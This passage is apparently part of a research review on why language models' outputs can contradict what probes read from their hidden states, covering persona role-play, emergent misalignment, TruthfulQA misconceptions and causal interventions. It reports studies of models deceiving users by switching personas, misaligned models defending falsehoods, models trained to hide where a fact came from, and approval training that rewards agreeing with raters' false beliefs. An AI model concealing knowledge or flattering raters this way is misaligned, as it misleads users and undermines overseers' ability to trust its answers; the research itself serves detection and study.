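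Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive system prompt was enough to make a model use a false fact in practical tasks and rough calculations. But the prompted model often abandoned the fact when a second model argued against it, or when the researchers told it to rely on common sense. Its hidden states also still represented the fact differently from genuine knowledge. Fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true produced much firmer beliefs, except where the fact contradicted basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

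Sturgeon and colleagues adapted two of these tests. In the challenge test, they inserted a persona's claim as the model's own first answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They used another model to judge whether the tested model defended the claim. In the generalization test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned as if the claim were true.

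After persona fine-tuning, Llama defended only about 14% of the claims believed in its personas' eras, but 64.9% of the true statements its personas would have accepted. Modesty therefore can't account for most of the difference, even though the Darwin prompt calls him modest and a cautious naturalist might back down when told that experts disagree. The fine-tuned models also often withdrew a claim while still speaking in character.

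The probe scores weakly predicted these responses. Persona-tuned models defended about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below the mean, and about 27% of claims whose score was one standard deviation above it. The correlation was 0.21, and it was positive for 14 of the 15 personas.

For the other two kinds of training, the tests and the probe agree less well. Character training made Llama defend claims believed in its persona's era slightly more often than the misaligned model defended its falsehoods, although the character-trained model's probe shift was smaller. The misaligned model defended its falsehoods 56% of the time, averaged over 13 categories. These included plain errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", which it also defended at high rates even though its representation of ordinary facts had hardly moved. It defended true statements only 35%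 of the time, so general stubbornness doesn't explain this. Defending a claim is therefore not reliable evidence that a model's hidden states represent it as true.

### The protection gap

Sturgeon and colleagues found that a persona's opinions affect the probe scores, so role-play changes more than the output. Taking on a persona lowered the scores of every category of statement, true or false, but it lowered those of era-believed statements least. At layer 30 of Llama, the system prompt lowered the scores of era-false statements by 1.88 points on the probe's raw scale and those of era-believed statements by only 0.91.

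They call the difference the protection gap:

protection gap = Δ(era-believed) − Δ(era-false),

where Δ is the change in average score after the model takes on the persona. At layer 56, it was +0.86 for system prompts, +0.93 for persona fine-tuning, +0.56 for character training and +0.46 for biographical facts. These are raw scores, so one cannot compare them with the shifts in the table. On the scale from 0 to 1, the gap for persona fine-tuning was only about +0.08 at layer 30.

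A second probe separated era-believed from era-false statements with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's (a cosine of −0.003). The truth probe therefore does not seem to be simply detecting what the persona would say. The model apparently represents "Darwin would agree with this" separately from "this is true", as the persona account requires.

Other results suggest that the protection gap reflects something weaker than belief. When the researchers gave Llama biographical facts about the wrong people, the gap was +0.67, compared with +0.88 for facts about the right person at the same layer. Encyclopedia-style facts produced a gap of +0.33. Much of the effect on Llama therefore doesn't depend on the persona, although on Qwen only facts about the right person produced a positive gap. A model that had adopted Darwin's outlook should also have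 begun to doubt modern truths he would have rejected, but neither prompting nor persona fine-tuning had that effect.

Character training on Llama did lower the probe's scores for truths that the persona's era rejected, and the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. At layer 56, its protection gap was +0.20 on the scale from 0 to 1, while persona fine-tuning showed none (−0.03). The layer-30 results, including the +0.124 for character training, deserve less weight because a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 of Llama once the statements appeared in chat format. At layer 56, it reached an AUROC of 0.92.

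The researchers also placed each statement in the user's turn, so the probe measured how the model processed a claim someone else had made. Rescoring the statements in the model's own turn, as Slocum and colleagues had done, did not change the results much. The probe may also be tracking plausibility, which is harder to rule out. Era-believed statements are falsehoods that sound right, and text about the aether becomes more likely once Darwin is the speaker. That alone could raise their scores relative to era-false statements, even if what the model represents as true stayed the same.

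### Whether a wide gap is a sign of bad motives

In Sturgeon and colleagues' results, a model harmlessly imitating Darwin states falsehoods that it still represents as false, while a misaligned model has partly shifted towards representing harmful falsehoods as true. This seems to be the reverse of what one would expect if a gap between knowledge and output were evidence of lying, because the models with the worst motives should then have the widest gaps. Among misaligned Llama models, the shift also grew with misalignment, from +0.28 in the model that gave misaligned answers 6% of the time to +0.51 in one that did so 38% of the time, though some of the larger figure came from a general rise that affected ordinary falsehoods too.

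The comparison is imperfect because the personas' falsehoods are mostly outdated beliefs, while the misaligned models' falsehoods concern atrocities, and the two sets may have started at different points on the scale. The amount of training also differed. To control for this, the researchers trained a model to imitate the mathematician Ada Lovelace on 7,049 examples, the same number a misaligned model had received. Llama's shift was +0.17 for the Lovelace model and +0.44 for the misaligned one. The amount of training therefore doesn't explain the difference, at least for Llama, but the subject matter still might.

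A more basic problem is that the gap narrowed only on some topics. When the misaligned model defends the claim that Paris is in Germany, its hidden states represent the claim as false about as clearly as before. So a misaligned model can have wide gaps as well as narrow ones. Character training also narrowed the gap, even though it taught the model to imitate harmless people, so a narrow gap doesn't indicate misalignment.

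These results also don't show what deliberate concealment looks like. Emergent misalignment makes a model give harmful answers, but nothing in the study suggests that the model was hiding what it knew. A model that withheld a fact on purpose would still have to represent that fact internally, so the gap between its output and the probe's reading could be just as wide as in a model playing a persona. We can therefore infer only that a wide gap is consistent with both role-play and concealment, because its size doesn't show which one produced it.

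The size of a gap may be better evidence of how a falsehood got into the model. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false facts in a marked part of Qwen3-8B's prompt. They read the hidden states with a Jacobian lens, which translates middle-layer states into the words they point towards. In the original model, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact.

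They then fine-tuned the model on documents that assumed thousands of false facts were true, with the relevant fact placed before each document. This gave the model no hidden purpose, but when they put a new false fact in the prompt, its hidden states were now similar to those for a true fact. On simple questions, the original model used the false fact without mentioning where it came from in 9% of answers, and the fine-tuned model did so in 86%.

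In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt. This improved its score on their main behavioural measure of belief but made the measure harder to trust, since the model might have learned only to stop mentioning the source.

### Characters who know too much

A model that played a character perfectly would not have the character show knowledge it had no way of getting. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested this in 480 scenes. In one, a character overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. The model's input lists the languages the character knows, and Spanish is not among them. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character mentions the mirror.

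Each scene has a twin with a different object and place, so that Zhang could subtract lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models, characters who could not understand the speech used its content 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. For characters who could not hear it, the figure was 72 points. Yet when Zhang asked the models directly whether the character could understand the speech, 10 of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. One character said, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying," and then said where the envelope was.

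The larger models in a family often did worse, perhaps because they extracted more of the information they were supposed to ignore. In the Qwen3.5 family, the leak grew from 14 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 83 points at 9 billion. Letting the model write the line as the scene's author instead of as the character barely helped, which weakens the comparison with a novelist.

Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below one point in the main conditions. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked 26 points when the input only listed the character's languages, and 3 points with more reasoning. Low leakage could depend on small details of the input, since the open-weight Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data.

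The two studies don't contradict each other, because Zhang's hidden facts were in the prompt, while the modern facts that Sturgeon's Darwin ignores come from training. But Zhang's results show that playing a character doesn't reliably keep the model's knowledge out of the answer. Someone who explains a false answer as role-play therefore has to show that the persona produced it, for example by checking whether the model still makes the error without the persona.

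### When the persona itself is the problem

*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes a chatbot's professed desire for self-preservation as "mere" role play. Even if that is right, Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while playing a part. For example, a user could lose real money to a fraudster who is only a character the chatbot is playing.

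Personas may explain emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give the answer in a training example. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious than an ordinary helpful assistant, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. Training on the same code doesn't make the model broadly misaligned if the user's prompt openly requests insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions.

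Marks and colleagues also cite work on GPT-4o that found an internal "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening this feature increased misaligned behaviour, and weakening it reduced that behaviour. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. On this account, an answer can come from a persona and still reflect a harmful aim, so it matters which persona the model adopted and whether the user asked for it.

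Researchers may be able to tell from a model's hidden states whether it is answering as a deceptive or an honest persona. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. Their work builds on the hypothesis that models learn truthful and untruthful personas from their training text. The characters' average hidden states varied most along a direction that separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and the default assistant lay near the honest group. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* also describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. A monitor that reads the persona would address motive more directly than a truth probe does, but Mahadik and Skapars tested only two small models and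 chose the characters themselves.

Personas also may not account for everything a model does. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. One outcome would lead to a task that Claude likes and the other to a harmful request. When the model continued the user's message, it made the coin land on the side that led to the pleasant task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. The base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, ranging from the Assistant's traits carrying over into other voices to preferences that belong to the underlying model.

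They also describe how a model could deceive without any persona lying. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's denial is sincere, but the model misleads the user either way. If a probe found the Olympic results in the model's hidden states, that alone would not show which behavior the model had learned.

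## Repeating what people commonly believe

A language model can state a false belief without playing any particular character, because many of the people who wrote its training text hold that belief. When researchers asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only, "You smash a mirror."

### Imitative falsehoods

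The mirror question comes from *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built to provoke such errors. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if the model's training text makes it a likely continuation. They contrast this with ordinary mistakes, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). A model that learns its training text better should make fewer multiplication errors but more imitative falsehoods.

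TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people would answer incorrectly, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues tested questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. Because "no comment" meets this standard, the researchers also judged whether each answer was informative.

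The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58% of questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. One person with internet access and about two minutes per question scored 94% and 87%. Those scores reflect what a careful person can look up, and the average person's beliefs may well be less accurate.

The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. To test whether odd phrasing caused this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these altered questions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores, which also suggests that the models were repeating misconceptions rather than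 failing because of the wording.

The benchmark alone can't show whether a model that repeats a misconception also represents the truth. Lin and colleagues noted that this would be hard to determine systematically with the interpretability methods of the time.

### Whether larger models still do worse

Larger models no longer seem less truthful than smaller ones. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that the most capable models now often score highest on the benchmark, and that even base models seem to improve with size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to human level.

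They also found that base models scored well below chat models on TruthfulQA, even when the two had similar results on standard capability tests. They attribute much of this difference to later training, which makes models more inclined to tell the truth. If so, many of a base model's errors on TruthfulQA don't come from a lack of knowledge.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and public rankings are little help in judging its successors. In May 2026, the top model on one TruthfulQA leaderboard was Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters and scored 66.9%.

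TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions can also often be answered correctly without reading them. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original version this way. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. Models scored much the same on both versions, so they had probably not been exploiting the flaw much. But *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that a classifier could still pick out true answers in the new version with 68.9% accuracy without the questions, using six features such as length, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. This matters for probes too, because many researchers train them on TruthfulQA.

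### Shifting a model towards true answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) looked for internal representations of the truth in models that were answering TruthfulQA questions incorrectly. They studied LLaMA-7B, a base model, and Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

Their probes read attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from other tokens and add it to the hidden state. They joined questions to their true or false reference answers, making 5,918 pairs, and recorded every head's output at the last token. They trained a separate linear probe for each head. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, on a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy.

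Li and colleagues report a difference of about 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers. But the two figures come from different tasks. The probe labels answers true or false, so it would be right about half the time by guessing. That baseline doesn't apply to the model, which writes its own answers.

To test whether these directions affect what the model writes, the researchers chose the heads with the most accurate probes and changed their outputs at every new token:

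new output = old output + α · σ · θ

Here θ is the head's truth direction, σ is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and α sets the strength of the push. θ worked best when it pointed from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. The researchers chose 48 heads.

With this change, Alpaca's combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. For LLaMA-7B, the effect depended on the direction:

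| Direction added | Combined score (%) | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Random | 31.2 | 25.8 |
| The probe's own weights | 34.8 | 27.0 |
| Average false to average true | 42.3 | 28.8 |

Since a random push did almost nothing, the learned directions have a causal effect on the model's answers. Li and colleagues also add the same vectors for every question, so the vectors can't supply the answer to any particular one. If the altered model gives a correct and specific answer, it must already have had the information. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy for clause (a) of the Codex test, that the model is capable of the right answer.

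This result is weaker evidence about why the unaltered model gave the wrong answer. The push may make the model write like a more cautious person, and the model answered "I have no comment" more often as the push grew stronger. Vicuna's truthfulness rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but judging by its combined score, the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Multiple-choice accuracy, which can't benefit from such evasions, hardly improved. But the same directions slightly improved LLaMA's choices on three other sets of questions, including a rise from 46.6% to 51.3% on real Google queries, so their effect isn't limited to TruthfulQA.

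A similar experiment on newer models had a smaller effect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, pushed the hidden states of Qwen2-7B along a truth direction. The model's error rate on TruthfulQA rose from 56% to 61% with a push towards "false" and fell to 52% with an equal push towards "true". A probe on the same model separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.94. The direction therefore sorts answers far better than it changes them, although the researchers scored the answers by word overlap, a crude method.

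### A gap confined to misconceptions

Cho and colleagues also compared a query with an internal measure on four sets of questions. The query asked Qwen2-7B whether an answer was correct and read the probability of "Yes". For the internal measure, they used labelled answers to find the few dimensions of the hidden state that best tracked correctness. They then compared a new answer's position, *x*, with the average positions of correct answers, μ_c, and incorrect ones, μ_i:

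conf(*x*) = e^(−‖*x* − μ_c‖) / (e^(−‖*x* − μ_c‖) + e^(−‖*x* − μ_i‖))

The result is above one half when *x* is closer to the correct average. The AUROC scores were:

| | TruthfulQA | SciQ (science exams) | FEVER (factual claims) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.477 | 0.952 | 0.931 | 0.925 |
| Internal measure | 0.929 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.914 |

The two methods nearly match except on TruthfulQA, as one would expect if the model repeats common beliefs. People usually write the truth about school science, so a model that imitates them would give the same answers as an honest expert. The answers would differ only where a falsehood is popular. It is much harder to think of a goal that would lead a model to mislead people about cracking their knuckles but not about chemistry.

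Cho and colleagues go further and say that the model's confidence on TruthfulQA runs opposite to the truth. But a score of 0.477 on 500 examples is so close to 0.5 that it could be chance, and the query scored 0.64 for the same model elsewhere in the paper. The model may have been unable to tell the misconceptions from the facts when asked. TruthfulQA also puts queries at a disadvantage, since its creators selected questions that a language model had answered wrongly.

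Another explanation for the gap is that the internal measure learned what misconceptions look like. Its labels came from TruthfulQA, where 25% of true answers open with a negation but only 6% of false ones do. A classifier could learn that catchy, confident claims are probably false and sober corrections are probably true. It would then do well on TruthfulQA even if the model did not represent which claims were true.

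Some evidence supports this explanation. *Judging by the Cover* tested classifiers on new questions where the false answers had the cues that usually mark true ones. One classifier, built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA, was right only 26.7% of the time, far below chance. Training it on a cleaned version of the benchmark raised this to 45.0%. Cho and colleagues also found that a probe trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 0.66 on the other three datasets for Qwen2-7B and 0.39 for Mistral-7B.

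Cho and colleagues tested whether their measure depended on style by rewording the answers, and a probe still reached 0.926 on questions it had not seen. However, the rewordings only added openings such as "To be precise" or "Simply put", so any hedging or negation in the original answers remained. Stronger evidence in their favour is that the six surface features reach an AUROC of only 0.715 on TruthfulQA, compared with the measure's 0.929. The measure must also depend on something else, though that could still be a feature of misconceptions rather than truth.

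Training a probe on several datasets, excluding the one used to test it, raised the average for Qwen2-7B from 0.66 to 0.905. Liu, Chen and colleagues had also found that varied training data helped. But this average covers only the three ordinary datasets. A more informative test would train the probe on ordinary facts and then check whether it recognises popular misconceptions as false.

Nearly all these scores also come from answers the researchers supplied. On CommonsenseQA, the internal measure's AUROC fell from 0.957 on supplied answers to 0.688 on answers Qwen2-7B chose itself. The measure's success on TruthfulQA is therefore not good evidence that the model registers an error when it makes one.

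### Truth as a cluster of speakers

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models learn to represent truth by grouping speakers. Reliable sources such as the BBC and the US Centers for Disease Control cover different subjects, but they share beliefs and a formal style. A model that learns to recognise this group can predict that its members will be right about new subjects too. Even when a prompt names no one, the model infers from the question whether a truthful or an untruthful kind of speaker is likely to answer, and continues accordingly.

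Two experiments with Alpaca support the idea. Before the model began to answer a question, a probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65% (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds). Fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning it on false answers lowered it to 10%.

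Neither result is decisive. The question's wording may reveal how hard the question is, and "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a clearer effect, lowering truthfulness to 31%.

The researchers then built a small artificial world where they controlled who told the truth. They trained a four-layer model from scratch on equations such as

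A | 3 op 2 = 5

where A is the speaker and "op" is an operation with one true meaning and one false one. If the true meaning is addition and the false one is subtraction, the true answer is 5 and the false answer is 1. In one version of the training data, some speakers were truthful about nearly every operation and others were wrong about nearly every operation. In the other version, each speaker was truthful about different operations, so there was no truthful group to learn.

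The researchers left some speakers' equations for one operation out of the training data, then tested the model on them. When the data contained a truthful group, the model gave true answers for the consistently truthful speaker and false answers for the consistently untruthful one. Without such a group, it tended to give false answers even for the most truthful speaker. Probes for truthfulness also worked better on unfamiliar operations when the data contained the group.

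For the version with a truthful group, Joshi and colleagues also probed the model's last layer for both answers, just before it wrote one. For the untruthful speaker, a probe recovered the true answer 92.7% of the time and the false answer 96.4% of the time. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation scored 47.8% and 24.6%. The model had apparently computed both answers and then output the one that fit the speaker.

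This model only predicts equations, yet its output can contradict what a probe reads from it. The speaker's label is enough to explain the gap. Real language models may work differently, because they have to infer the speaker from the text and because one answer may be much easier to compute than the other. But the experiment shows that imitation alone can produce the pattern that people sometimes interpret as lying.

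### Whether training on approval adds a motive

Developers often train chatbots further by rewarding answers that human raters or other models prefer. Li and colleagues point out that this teaches a model to please its raters, and that some form of deception could be the best way to do so. If a rater believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model could earn a higher rating by agreeing. A model that internally represented the claim as false but agreed to get that rating would have divergent motivation, since its developers wanted true answers.

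But the gap doesn't require such training. LLaMA-7B and the original GPT-3 repeated misconceptions after learning only to predict text. GPT-2, another base model, also shows a gap on TruthfulQA. In Cho and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was 0.44 for the query and 0.80 for the probe, although a model that weak may not have understood the query.

Approval training also doesn't seem to make models repeat misconceptions more often overall. Li and colleagues cite early studies in which this training barely improved TruthfulQA scores, and the benchmark's creators now attribute a substantial improvement to later training, including training on human feedback. But this doesn't rule out a goal of pleasing raters. Raters who check their facts will reward true answers about broken mirrors, so an honest model and a model whose only goal is approval would both improve.

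The two should differ when a rater holds a false belief and the model can tell. Even then, agreeing with the rater wouldn't prove a motive, because a base model might also continue a misinformed conversation with more misinformation. A better test would compare the same model before and after approval training to see whether the training makes it agree more often with false beliefs that a probe can still identify as false.

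## Retrieving the right answer but failing to use it

A hidden state usually contains much more than the model needs for its answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed pictures of coloured shapes to models that process images and text, and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word." For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the hidden states identified the colour of the object in question with 85% accuracy, compared with 12% for guessing. A probe given only the scores for "yes" and "no" reached 14%, while one given the scores of a few dozen of the most probable tokens reached 84%. The model's output scores therefore contained information about the colour, but the colour had almost no bearing on the choice between "yes" and "no".

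Nothing went wrong in that case, because a one-word answer has no room for a colour. But a model can also retrieve the right answer and then fail to use it in later computation. A probe will then find the right answer, and the output will contradict it.

### Presence without use

A probe's accuracy can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) explains that this is because researchers train the probe separately, on the hidden states of an already trained model, without involving the model's own output.

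Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used small networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another to demonstrate the problem. They trained some of the networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences almost as well from these networks as from networks trained on mixed tenses. For the simplest type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.2% and 82.4% respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

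Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers started from random word vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. A network can evidently carry information its task doesn't require. Large language models learn from text on many subjects, so they probably carry far more such information.

### Removing a property and watching the output

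To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can delete it from the hidden states and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an earlier language model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then removed the direction it used. For a probe with a single direction *w* of length one, the new hidden state is

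*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*) *w*

They trained another probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered hidden states to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since any large deletion could reduce accuracy. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%, because in this version of the test the words it was predicting were included in its input.

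| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy without the property (%) | Word accuracy without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe could easily tell where phrases start, but deleting that information lowered BERT's accuracy only from 57.7% to 56.9% when the words were hidden from it, as in its training. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much the model depended on the property.

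Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. A deletion therefore shows only whether the computation after that point depends on the property. Deletion can also remove unrelated information. To check for this, the researchers gave the property back to the model, which restored most of the lost accuracy except when the property was grammatical relations between words. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiments with more precise deletion methods.

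Marks and Tegmark copied hidden states from one run to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that copying tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour, while deletion tests the effect of losing it. Li and colleagues were also testing whether the information was enough when they pushed their models towards true answers, so their result can't show how much the unaltered models relied on the direction they used.

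### A hidden state with two numbers

An invented example shows how a model could represent a fact clearly and still get it wrong. Suppose a hidden state contains only two numbers. The first tracks whether a statement is true, and the second how plausible it sounds. "Reno is further west than Los Angeles" is true but sounds implausible, so its hidden state is *h* = (2, −1).

The probe's direction is (1, 0), so it reads only the first number:

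probe score = 1 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 2

The readout's direction is (0.2, 1), so it gives the second number five times as much weight as the first:

readout score = 0.2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = −0.6

A positive score means "true" in both cases, so the probe labels the statement correctly while the model answers "false". The error comes entirely from the readout's weights, not from a goal.

A false statement that sounds right might have the hidden state (−2, 1), which gives a readout score of 0.6. This is higher than the true statement's score, so no cut-off can separate the two correctly. A new cut-off could, however, correct the constant bias described earlier.

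We can also apply both kinds of causal test to this example. Deleting the first number leaves (0, −1), which changes the readout score to −1. The model still answers "false", so the truth signal was not deciding its answer. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction would change the answer only if the push were larger than 3, since 0.2 × (2 + 3) − 1 = 0. This is one way a direction could classify statements very well but have little effect on the model's output, as Marks and Tegmark found for their logistic probe.

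### A readout that lags behind

Something like this happens in real models early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. One test used phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" because "keys" is plural. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is".

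After 512 training steps, about 0.4% of its training, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's hidden states could tell singular subjects from plural ones almost perfectly, but the model's choice of verb was still no better than chance. He et al. give the same explanation as in the two-number example. The probe learns whichever direction best separates singular from plural, while the model can use only the direction given by the difference between its readout vectors for the two verbs. Until the two directions align, the hidden states encode whether the subject is singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb doesn't reflect it.

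They also applied readouts from other intermediate stages of training to the step-512 hidden states, and even the best of these was at chance, so the readout was not the only thing that had to change. On ordinary text, however, the readout from step 1,000, applied to Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256, predicted the next word considerably better than the model's own readout.

To test the cause, the researchers trained three small models from scratch that differed only in how fast the readout learned. This time they probed for how common the next word would be. The slower the readout learned, the larger the early gap between the probe and the model's output. The gap closed by step 2,048 with the slowest readout and by step 1,024 with the others, and all three models ended up with nearly the same overall performance. Changing a training setting was thus enough to widen or narrow a gap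 between what a model encodes and what it outputs.

But these models had only 31 million parameters and one training run each. In Pythia, too, the output caught up with the probe on several tasks as training went on. A readout that learns slowly is therefore unlikely to explain most gaps in finished models, although the readout can still give the wrong weight to some information in the hidden state after training.

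### Available and used information

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, offer a way to quantify the difference between presence and use. Let *V* be the correct answer, *H* the hidden state from which the model answers, and *Y* the candidate answer that the model prefers. The mutual information *I*(*V*; *H*) is the amount by which knowing *H* reduces uncertainty about *V*. They define

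available information = *I*(*V*; *H*)

used information = *I*(*V*; *Y*)

routing efficiency = *I*(*V*; *Y*) / *I*(*V*; *H*)

Because the model computes *Y* from *H*, *Y* can't contain more information about the correct answer than *H* does. Routing efficiency therefore lies between 0 and 1. A low value means the hidden state identifies the answer but the output doesn't reflect it.

"Used" has a technical meaning here. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and its hidden state always identifies the correct answer. The available information is then one bit per question.

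| How the model answers | Accuracy | Used information | Routing efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 100% | 1 bit | 1 |
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0 bits | 0 |
| Always the opposite of the truth | 0% | 1 bit | 1 |

A model that reliably gives the wrong answer has perfect routing efficiency, because anyone who knew its habit could work out the truth from what it said. The model has to use the correct answer to avoid it every time. Low routing efficiency therefore describes a model whose answers don't depend on the truth, and a consistent liar would not have it.

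### Losing track of a value in a long prompt

Karim and colleagues applied the idea to errors in which a model fails to report something stated in its prompt. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, and then asks for KEY1. The filler repeats the wrong value twelve times. They separated errors in which the model chose a wrong value from those in which it produced something else, such as a punctuation mark.

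Qwen2.5-3B answered 99.9% of these prompts correctly when each stretch of filler was 128 tokens long, but only 10.7% at 256 tokens and almost none at 512. At 256 tokens, 65% of its errors were wrong values, and at 512 tokens 98% were. These shares also depend on what the filler contains. When the filler was one token repeated 256 times, 79% of the errors were not values at all.

In a second run of the test with 256 tokens, the researchers trained a linear probe on the final layer. When the model chose a wrong value, the probe recovered the correct one 74% of the time. They compare this with a chance level of 2%, because there were about 50 candidate words. But the prompt assigned only two of those words to keys, so a probe that detected both words but not which one belonged to KEY1 could be right about half the time. The 74% is clearly above that level, but the 39% at 512 tokens is not. In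 a harder task, where the model had to recall the first of three values given to the same key, the probe scored 35% at 256 tokens, close to the one in three expected from picking randomly among those values.

The researchers convert accuracy into information with Fano's inequality. If there are *M* equally likely answers and the error rate is ε, then

*I*(*V*; *Y*) ≥ log *M* − *h*(ε) − ε log(*M* − 1)

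where *h*(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε). Fifty equally likely answers carry 3.91 nats of information, a nat being about 1.44 bits. The model preferred the correct value in 25.5% of all trials, so it used at least 0.45 nats. Applying the same formula to the probe's 74% gives 2.32 nats. Dividing one figure by the other would not give a reliable routing efficiency, since the first is only a minimum and the second comes from error trials alone. Karim and colleagues themselves treat the second figure as a rough guide.

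In their most striking result, restating the correct value every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 out of 400 to 399 out of 400 with 1,024 tokens of filler. This rules out a basic inability to follow the question. But the reminders repeat the answer near the question, so they mainly increase the information available to the model. The researchers did not run probes at 1,024 tokens, and the declining probe scores suggest that little of the answer may have reached the final hidden state at that distance. They also describe two controls, irrelevant reminders and reminders of the wrong value, but report no results for them.

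Results on a more natural task with 8- and 9-billion-parameter models were mixed. Without reminders, Gemma-2-9b's accuracy rose from 33% with no filler to 82% with 2,048 tokens of filler, the opposite of what we would expect if distance caused the failure. With reminders, its accuracy was at or near 100% at every filler length.

The evidence that an answer was present but unused is therefore good for one small model at a moderate distance and weaker elsewhere. Where it holds, the explanation is mundane, since adding 128 tokens to each stretch of filler was enough to make the model lose track of "apple".

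### Late layers and two-step questions

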